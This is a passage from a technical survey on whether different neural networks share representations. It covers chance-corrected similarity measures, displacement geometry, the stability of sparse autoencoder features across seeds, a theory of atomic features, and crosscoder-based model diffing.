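A translator trained on encyclopaedia text and search queries did much worse on medical records. Only 8 percent of translations from Granite to GTE were correct, and 1 percent from GTR to E5. Yet the average cosine similarity for Granite to GTE hardly changed, at 0.85. The translations were probably in the right region, but not precise enough to pick out one record among thousands of similar ones.

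Dar (2025) showed in *mini-vec2vec* that the translation can be much simpler. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters and computes how similar the clusters are to one another. It then looks for the pairing of clusters across the two models that makes these similarities agree best. It fits a rotation to this rough match and refines it by repeatedly matching nearby embeddings. Dar reports that the method matches or beats vec2vec with 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million, using a linear map that is close to a rotation. So for text embedding models, the similarities between groups of inputs are distinctive enough to identify the groups. This is strong evidence of shared geometry, though only among models of one kind.

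### How much agreement chance produces

To interpret a score of 0.16, we need to know what unrelated networks would score. For mutual nearest neighbours, the expected score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. For CKA, the expected score depends on the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger networks get higher scores without agreeing more.

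The first is width. In a layer with many more units than there are inputs, random activations are nearly at right angles to one another. Each input is then similar only to itself in both networks, so the two tables of similarities look alike. For independent random activations with d units in each network, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs, that is already about 0.5. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which should lower this chance level, but Gröger and colleagues found that it still rose with width in pretrained vision models. They also proved that when two networks do share some structure, CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed, however weak the true agreement is.

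Depth can also inflate the similarity score. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often try all pairs and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models have more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for the true pairs of image and caption. If the study reports the best of all layer pairs, take the best.
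2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, including the search over layers. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the true one, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
4. Convert the true score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ.

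Shuffling removes only the pairing of inputs between the two networks. Each network keeps its width, depth and arrangement of inputs, so the shuffled scores show what these two networks would score by chance. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models, before and after the correction. *Procrustes similarity* measures how closely the best rotation aligns two representations. They computed it for fewer models because it takes a lot of computation.

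| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in overall geometry largely disappears, while the trend in neighbourhoods survives. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. But Gröger and colleagues removed most of the evidence that stronger models agree *more* in their overall geometry, which a claim of convergence requires.

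Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to very short distances, and for most pairs of models the scores were no higher than chance. The models thus match to some extent in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are. They call their weaker claim, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

### Adding more inputs

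Even the surviving agreement may be coarser than "neighbour" suggests. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a red sports car may be the only other car, in which case both models will match the two. In a collection of millions, the models might disagree even though both matches are sensible. The nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

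In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the nearest neighbours of the same inputs in the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. They kept the same 1,024 captioned images as queries while enlarging the pool of possible neighbours. With ten neighbours, agreement fell from 0.135 in the original pool to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which also falls as the pool grows. But two models with the same geometry would score 1 at any pool size.

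Matching a fixed number of neighbours gets harder as the pool grows, so scores should fall somewhat even between very similar models. Koepke and colleagues checked this by comparing models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 percent of inputs at every pool size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 did for 35 to 45 percent. Scores between models of the same kind fell by at most half, while the score between text and images fell about fiftyfold. With new captions of about 500 words, the scores were higher but still fell as the pool grew, so poor captions were not the main cause either.

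Agreement between text and images stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the pool, about the same proportion as ten neighbours among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is really agreement about broad categories. Likewise, in a pool of a million, the trend with model strength disappears with ten neighbours and returns when the number of neighbours is 1 percent of the pool.

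The trend also fails to extend to many newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original set-up. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the earlier trend line predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average similarity each time would have. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

Some of their results suggest that text and vision models share more than categories. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. With long captions, the correlation between text and images reached only 51 to 58 percent of the level between two vision models, but it reached 77 to 85 percent when they compared images within each class of object separately. The similarities among dogs of one breed, for example, are therefore partly the same in text and vision models,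 even though an image's nearest neighbour is seldom the same in both. Overall similarity would have looked higher with CKA, at 83 to 92 percent of the level between vision models. Three directions carried 80 percent of CKA's weight, and text and images matched most closely along those three.

These criticisms make the second criterion, agreement beyond chance, more exact. Two networks' representations must agree more when their inputs are matched than when they are mismatched, with the same search for the best layers in both cases. The agreement must also hold as new inputs fill the gaps between the old ones. Language models of the same family meet this standard fairly well, although their nearest neighbours still differ for about four inputs in ten. Representations of text and images meet it only for coarse structure.

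An even stricter baseline could come from shuffling captions only within a category, so that each picture of a dog gets another dog's caption. Shuffling all the captions shows how closely networks match when they have nothing in common, and any two networks that can tell dogs from cars will match more closely than that. Shuffling within categories would show whether the networks share anything finer than the categories themselves.

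### Comparing the steps between inputs

Later the same year, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) replied to the critics in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, arguing that both sides had looked for shared structure in the wrong place. Two maps of a city can give a landmark different coordinates and still show the same direction from the station to the cathedral. They therefore compare *displacements*, the steps from one input to another. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for input i in two models, the score is the cosine of the angle between aᵢ − aⱼ and bᵢ − bⱼ.

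Two models need a common set of axes before their representations can be compared point by point. Shang and colleagues reduced each representation to the same number of dimensions, rescaled it so that it varied equally in every direction, and fitted one rotation on a set of paired inputs. They then measured agreement on other inputs. The study covered 25 vision models and 19 language models. They used captioned photographs to compare individual inputs, and compared concepts by averaging the activations for all inputs in a class, such as dogs.

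| Models compared | Displacements between single inputs | Displacements between concepts | Positions of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Displacement agreement was close to zero for untrained networks, so neither the designs nor the fitted rotation can explain these results. The results satisfy the first half of the criterion, even between vision and language networks.

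Much of the contrast between displacements and positions probably comes from each model's own average activation, which Shang and colleagues added back after the rotation, before comparing positions. These averages differ between models, which lowers the agreement between positions, but they cancel out in a displacement. For random pairs of inputs, displacements should agree about as well as positions would if the averages were left out, as they are in CKA. The finding is therefore mainly that one rotation, after rescaling, partly aligns the representations.

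How closely displacements align depends on the models. The square of the cosine between a displacement and its counterpart gives the share of the displacement's squared length that lies along the counterpart. That share is 83 percent for concepts in two language models, but across vision and language it is 24 percent for concepts and 10 percent for single inputs. For comparison, fine-tuning the vision model CLIP for ten epochs on a standard image set reduced its displacement agreement with the original model from 1 to 0.72 in the deep layers.

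These results also do not contradict those of Koepke and colleagues, who found that text and images disagree on fine detail. Averaging over a class removes that detail, and most steps between randomly chosen inputs are long, such as from a dog to a bridge rather than from one terrier to another. Adding more inputs would not change that. Shang and colleagues did not measure CKA or neighbour overlap on their models, and they list pairs from within one class as a question for later work. Measuring agreement on steps between close neighbours, in pools of increasing size, would test the second half of the criterion.

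### Why shared geometry does not pair features

Even if two networks got perfect scores on every test so far, we wouldn't know which feature of one corresponds to which feature of the other. Rotating a representation X by Q doesn't change its table of similarities, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. This is why networks A and B have the same geometry, even though no unit of A correlates with any unit of B at more than 0.71. We therefore can't use a measure that gives the same score for every rotation to identify which axes are meaningful.

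Dar's method doesn't get around this, even though it recovers the rotation from the geometry. A rotation provides a partner for every direction, including directions that stand for nothing in particular. We could use it to carry a feature from one network to the other only if we had already found the feature by other means. The rotation can also be ambiguous. In the digit classifiers of Truong and Phan, all ten digits lie at nearly equal distances from one another, so any relabelling fits almost equally well, and we can't use those distances to work out which cluster in one network corresponds to the sevens in the other.

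A philosophical version of this problem, called the disjunction problem, concerns what a representation is about. A state that responds to dogs, and also to foxes at dusk, could represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis, cannot solve this problem, and that solving it may require analyzing how a system uses its representations for a task. The same problem arises in practice with the detectors for fur and for dog bodies that Olah and colleagues warn about, and it applies to whole geometries as much as to single detectors.

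Choosing axes requires a further assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) separates the hypothesis that networks recover the same underlying space from the hypothesis that this space is *sparse*, meaning that each input involves only a few of many possible features. Methods that compare geometry need only the first hypothesis, while dictionary methods such as SAEs need both. Sparsity helps because inputs with a single active feature lie along that feature's direction, so the activations form spokes instead of an even cloud. The spokes remain recognisable after a rotation, so researchers can pair their directions between networks.

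## Whether the features to be matched are stable

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find each network's features before matching them. An SAE is itself a trained network with its own random seed, so two SAEs trained on the same activations may produce different dictionaries of features. Suppose two dictionaries of network A share only 30 percent of their features. If a dictionary of network B also shares 30 percent of its features with one of A's, we learn little about whether the networks differ, because two dictionaries of A differ just as much. This is why the third criterion requires stable features.

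Some studies of dictionary features compare two networks. Others compare two dictionaries learned from the same network, which shows only how reliable the method is. The percentages from these two kinds of study are easy to confuse.

### How researchers match dictionary features

Each dictionary feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the decoder vector is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. If both dictionaries describe the same network, their vectors lie in the same space, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity. The axes of two different networks are unrelated and may differ in number, so researchers instead correlate the features' responses to the same text, as they do with neurons.

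The choice between nearest match and one-to-one assignment seems to matter little here. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on dictionaries of GPT-2, and the two sets of matched features were 98 percent the same.

The usual threshold for a match within one network is a cosine of 0.7. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15, so hardly any features match by chance. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, and only half of one's squared length lies along the other. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore checked whether matched features of Pythia-70m respond to the same text, and found that they mostly do. The median correlation between partners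 was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 between a feature and its second-best match.

### Pairing features between language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared two networks at a time, such as Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. They paired each dictionary feature of one model with the most correlated feature of the other. They then removed features that responded most to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest examples, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20 percent of pairs typically remained, but only 7 percent did for two versions of Llama 3.

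Lan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining features were arranged alike, for example whether features for "anger" and "grief" that have similar directions in one model have partners with similar directions in the other. Their first measure, *SVCCA*, keeps the main directions of each set of decoder vectors, finds the weighted sums that correlate best between the sets, and averages those correlations, so it allows any linear map between them. Their second, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), is stricter because it compares the distances between features. For a middle layer of each Gemma-2 model, SVCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. RSA gave 0.195, against 0.0004, which is also far above chance but means that the distances agree only weakly.

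Lan and colleagues also ran a harder test than shuffling all the pairs: they compared features within a category and shuffled partners only inside that category. For 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.83 with the true partners and 0.15 with shuffled ones. The 21 country features of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B did not pass the test, with 0.39 for the true partners and 0.17 for shuffled ones. For most categories, then, the two models share structure finer than the category itself.

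These results apply only to the fifth of the pairs that passed the filters, and the filtering raised the scores. The other pairs may have been discarded because the networks represent different things, or because the dictionaries divided the same things differently. Lan and colleagues also used a small sample of text, 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature that responds to one token in 5,000 would fire four or five times in that sample, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

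### Two dictionaries of one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much of the mismatch could come from the SAEs. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted two features as shared if the best one-to-one matching of encoder vectors and the best one-to-one matching of decoder vectors both paired them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared about 30 percent of their features, and two of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160m shared 42 percent.

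Some of the features without a good match were still meaningful. One dictionary of Pythia-160m had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network "truly" uses. They attribute the differences between dictionaries to the training objective, which has many local optima, so an SAE's starting point affects which one it reaches.

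Features differ greatly in how often they recur. Across nine dictionaries of Pythia-160m, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features must therefore appear in nearly every dictionary, and many others in very few.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured feature stability by training 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

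Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features by removing each kind from the reconstruction and running GPT-2 on what was left. Because unstable features fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing stable features still reduced the variance explained and worsened GPT-2's predictions much more. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in many of their features and still share most of what the model's predictions depend on. Many unstable features responded to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

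The directions of unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and the main directions of one dictionary's unstable features account well for those of a dictionary trained with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries cover the same region of activation space but use different axes within it. They tested this on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 features almost always reappeared across SAEs with different seeds, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

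Something similar could happen with the months of the year, which several language models arrange in a circle. An SAE could divide the circle at many different points and reconstruct it about equally well. If so, researchers would do better to match the whole circle between two networks than to match single entries. But the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example of the plane suggests. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and that many dimensions would also capture about 60 percent of the variance of random directions.

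Instability also depends on the type of SAE. *TopK* SAEs keep the k largest coefficients for each token and set the rest to zero, while *JumpReLU* SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry. The table gives some of the results for SAEs with 16,384 entries on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Type of SAE | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
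| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The SAEs in the last two rows describe the same network equally well, yet one has three times as many unstable features. At least some of the instability must therefore come from the SAE. ReLU dictionaries are the most stable but reconstruct the activations least accurately, so the most stable method isn't necessarily the best choice. Longer training helps only up to a point. With TopK, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

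Stability can still catch a problem that other checks miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the SAEs' features could score well. A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that a feature is worth matching.

### The atomic theory

One might conclude from all this that networks have no definite set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that they may have one after all, and that SAEs recover part of it. Their postulate is that a model's representation of any text x has the form

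f(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

The a's are M fixed directions of length 1, called *atoms*. Each zᵢ(x) is zero or positive and gives the strength of atom aᵢ in text x. There may be far more atoms than dimensions, but no text uses more than K of them.

The postulate also requires a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. As a result, no representation can be written in two different ways using at most K atoms each. If z and z′ each use at most K atoms and Az = Az′, then v = z − z′ has at most 2K nonzero entries and Av = 0. The inequality then implies that v = 0, so z = z′.

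The uniqueness theorem needs one more condition, which Peng and colleagues call richness. For every set of K atoms there must be texts that use only those atoms, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Now consider any rival dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly and obeys the same kind of inequality. It must consist of the same atoms, perhaps in a different order, if it meets any one of these conditions:

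- it has M entries and uses at most K at a time;
- it uses fewer than K at a time, whatever its size;
- it has fewer than M entries and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

A smaller dictionary can therefore exist only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many entries. Peng and colleagues explain why with the example of someone who sees the same tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

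Richness is a demanding condition because real text does not contain every combination of K concepts, and some combinations are impossible. For example, a text about dogs is always about animals, so the concept "dog" cannot occur without "animal". The theorem also assumes that the dictionary reproduces the representations without error, but real SAEs are approximate and probably too small.

Peng and colleagues deal with real SAEs through what they call the *recovery principle*. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that use atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. They prove that a dictionary with m entries recovers, approximately, every atom with

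pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The proof assumes that the SAE uses the right K and comes close to the best possible reconstruction. It also assumes that no atom always accompanies another, although a separate theorem covers families such as "animal" and "dog". As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold. Different dictionaries should therefore contain the same common atoms and differ in how they handle the rare ones.

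The guarantee is weak in practice. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of m, so covering twice as many atoms requires a dictionary with four times as many entries. Peng and colleagues, however, found much better recovery in simulations.

They tested the theory separately on two text embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 73 percent of the Gemini features and 69 percent of the Nemotron features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. They also trained dictionaries on five different collections of text, and any two of these dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. Principal components, which also depend on the training text, matched in at most 15 percent of cases and typically in about 1 percent.

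The theory also offers an explanation for *feature splitting*, in which several specific features in a larger dictionary replace a general feature of a small one. A small SAE may combine atoms that often occur together into a single entry, which Peng and colleagues call a *molecule*. One Gemini feature responded to words that begin with "a". In the smallest dictionary, it responded to 96 percent of words beginning with "ab". In a dictionary with 2,048 entries, it responded to only 24 percent, because another entry combined "begins with a" and "begins with ab". In the largest dictionary, which had room for both atoms, it responded to 95 percent. But the dip disappeared when the small dictionaries could use as many entries at once as the largest one, so the limit on active entries may matter more than the size of the dictionary.

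### Why 30 percent and 70 percent are compatible

The two studies varied different things and counted different features, so the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found does not necessarily contradict the 70 percent that Peng and colleagues found.

| Study | Networks compared | What was varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | One | Seed | 30% of features shared (131,000 entries) |
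| Gerasimov and colleagues | One | Seed | Average feature reappears 75% of the time (16,384 entries) |
| Peng and colleagues | One | Dictionary size | About 70% of features in a 4,096-entry dictionary persist in all larger ones |
| Peng and colleagues | One | Training text | 26–59% of features shared (16,384 entries) |
| Lan and colleagues | Two | Network | About 20% of pairs survive filtering |
| Peng and colleagues | Two | Network | 8% of features match (131,072 entries) |

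Paulo and Belrose looked for every feature of a large dictionary, including thousands of rare ones, in another dictionary of the same size. Peng and colleagues started from a small dictionary of 4,096 features, which should be mainly common ones, and searched dictionaries up to 32 times as large. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2 percent of the entries in the largest dictionary. Even if two dictionaries of that largest size shared only 30 percent of their features, or about 39,000, those could easily include all 2,900. Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

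The studies also used different networks and different rules for a match, so their numbers do not confirm the theory. We would expect these numbers if common features are stable and rare ones are not, but that could also be true without atoms.

The last row of the table bears most directly on whether two networks share features. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, Peng and colleagues found 11,000 pairs, or 8 percent, with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 pairs, or 21 percent, at a threshold of 0.5. The matches include quite specific features, such as one for trigonometric half-angle identities. But we can't tell whether 8 percent is low without knowing how well two Gemini dictionaries with different seeds would match under the same rule. The two networks would reach more than a quarter of the attainable agreement if those Gemini dictionaries shared 30 percent of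 their features, but only about a ninth if they shared 75 percent. Training two dictionaries per network would settle this. Researchers can also avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one shared dictionary on both networks, though the shared training may itself create matches.

### Crowded features and scarce data

Two studies from late 2026 each compared dictionaries of one network at a time. Lim and colleagues looked for ways to predict whether a feature is stable without training more SAEs. The best single measurement was *crowding*, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature of Pythia-70m, crowding alone identified the stable one 82 percent of the time, and six measurements together did so 87 percent of the time. A predictor trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger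 Pythia models. Researchers could use such a predictor to leave out unstable features before they compare two networks.

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable, although they had expected isolated ones to be. Their result also fits poorly with the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues treat crowding as a sign of molecules, whose directions are similar because they contain the same atom. In their Gemini dictionaries, the typical cosine between directions for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" fell from 0.14 to 0.01 as the number of entries rose from 32,768 to 131,072. If they are right, many of the stable features that Lim and colleagues found may be molecules. Different seeds could produce the same molecule as long as the dictionary size and training text stay the same, so a feature that survives a change of seed may still disappear in a larger dictionary.

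The sparsity setting can matter even more than crowding. Of the Pythia-70m features, 64 percent were stable with 64 active entries per token, but only 3 percent were stable with 256. A low match between two networks might therefore result only from a poor choice of k, the number of active entries per token.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference even with little data, but by Paulo and Belrose's rule, only 2 percent of features matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 percent at 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are stable.

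Even these figures may be too favourable. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example matches pair features at the same position in both dictionaries, such as entry 2782 with entry 2782. This would almost never happen by chance among thousands of entries, so the SAEs probably started from the same random numbers. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection in which all the SAEs had the same seed. The shared seed may partly explain why features match across its layers.

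Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data must converge as the data grow, under four conditions. One is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The atomic theory would be a reason to believe this, but nobody has shown that it holds for a real language model.

### Whether features are discrete units at all

If networks have no definite list of features, improving SAEs will never make their dictionaries fully agree. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) argues that researchers had slipped from the claim that networks represent many things as directions, for which Smith sees good evidence, to a much bolder one. The bolder claim is that a large enough catalogue of directions, each with one clear meaning, would describe everything a network does.

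One of Smith's objections is that concepts have no natural smallest unit. "Dog" could be one feature, a family of features for breeds, or both. The atomic theory addresses this by allowing atoms for both "dog" and "greyhound", and it predicts that a large dictionary will contain both. It also replaces the vague idea of a simple concept with a condition on how efficiently a dictionary describes the data.

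Another of Smith's examples shows how stability can mislead. A network represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. An SAE with nine entries that can use only one at a time will learn "red circle", "blue square" and the other seven combinations. If colours and shapes always have the same strength, there are only nine different activations, so every successful run finds the same nine entries, even though the network built the activations from six directions.

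An SAE with six entries that may use two at a time could find those parts, but it need not, because we can add any vector v to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any sum: (c + v) + (s − v) = c + s. SAEs trained from different seeds may therefore find different sets of six directions. In this case the accurate kind of description is less stable than the memorised one. The example does not satisfy richness, because the strengths never vary and no object has two colours at once. Whether real text is closer to the theorem or to the coloured shapes is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between features.

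Smith's deeper objection is that a network's knowledge may not be represented explicitly anywhere in it. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched many moves ahead. Its choice depends on the whole search, and the reasons may not be stored in any single place. Two such programs could choose moves in the same way without having any features that researchers could match. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title, and remained sceptical even of atoms that need not have a human meaning.

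Smith also noted in 2024 that, if the bold claim is true, large enough dictionaries should converge on a set of true features, but knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The persistent features that Peng and colleagues found are such evidence, though they come from text embeddings, which are a favourable setting. A text embedding is a finished summary of a passage, so we would expect it to represent the contents explicitly, whereas the knowledge Smith has in mind would lie in the steps that produce the summary. Peng and colleagues propose testing the residual stream next, which would test the theory closer to those steps.

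## Dictionaries trained on several networks at once

A *shared dictionary* is trained on the activations of several networks at once. Each entry belongs to every network from the start, which avoids the disagreements between separately trained dictionaries. But the training may force features into a shared entry when they had no real counterpart in the other networks, so the fourth criterion requires that the match existed before the comparison.

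### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the best-known kind of shared dictionary, the *crosscoder*. Let x and y be the activations of two networks on the same text. The crosscoder computes one list of feature activations from both:

f = ReLU(Ex + Fy + c),

where E and F are encoder weights, one set per network, and c is a constant. Each entry i has two decoder vectors, uᵢ for the first network and vᵢ for the second. The reconstructions x̂ and ŷ are the sums of fᵢuᵢ and fᵢvᵢ over all entries, plus a constant for each network. Training minimises

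‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖).

The two decoder vectors can point in different directions and have different numbers of dimensions, so the networks don't need to share axes. The length of each vector shows how much the entry contributes to reconstructing that network's activations. The *relative decoder norm*, ‖uᵢ‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖), is near 0.5 for an entry that contributes equally to both networks, and near 1 or 0 for an entry that contributes to only one.

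Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The entries fell into three clear groups by relative norm. Four to five thousand were exclusive to each model, and about 99 percent were shared. The two decoder vectors of a shared entry nearly always pointed the same way. Their directions can be compared because a fine-tuned model inherits its axes from the base model. For a few thousand shared entries, however, the directions were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model used these concepts in a new way.

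### How the loss decides what counts as shared

A shared entry has an advantage in training, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose an entry lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each network that has the feature, and adds 2 to the penalty for each. A feature exclusive to one network then lowers the loss by 3, and a feature shared by two lowers it by 6. If the dictionary has room for only one, training will favour the shared feature. The exclusive feature would have to be active twice as often to lower the loss by as much.

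In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to several unrelated things. Simulations suggested that a shortage of entries was the cause, since exclusive entries were unusually active in a dictionary with 1,024 entries for 700 true features but not in one with 4,096 entries for 450.

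The same shortage can produce false matches. Suppose one network has a feature for fur and the other has a feature for dog bodies, and their strengths have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. A single entry that tracks their average explains (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90 percent, of the variance of each. Merging the two features reduces accuracy only slightly and frees an entry for something else. The merged entry has a relative norm of 0.5, so it looks like a shared feature. We can't check whether it behaves the same way in both networks, because the crosscoder computes only one activation for it.

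The penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the first network and only 0.15 in the second. If the second decoder vector has length b, the second network contributes (0.15 − b)² + λb to the loss. With λ = 0.4, this is smallest at b = 0, so the feature seems to be missing from the second network. The penalty is also the same for one shared entry as for two exclusive entries that are always active together, so training may split a shared feature into two exclusive entries.

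Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found both errors in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It had 3,176 entries that seemed exclusive to the chat model. They tested whether each entry could help explain the base model's activations and found that most were not specific to the chat model. A crosscoder without the penalty, which kept only the largest feature activations in each batch of text, made far fewer of these errors. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, adds a further safeguard by training a second crosscoder as a control. It relies on condition-specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many as the control.

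### Reserving entries for one network

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different companies, where the bias towards shared features is a greater problem. They trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, without a penalty on decoder length, and found no entry that belonged to one model alone. Even the 500 entries that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

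Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary into three parts before training. In the main experiment, 5 percent of the 131,072 entries could encode and reconstruct only Llama's activations, 5 percent only Qwen's, and the other 90 percent both. The loss still adds the two reconstruction errors, but Qwen's error provides no training signal to the entries reserved for Llama, so training does not push them to describe Qwen as well.

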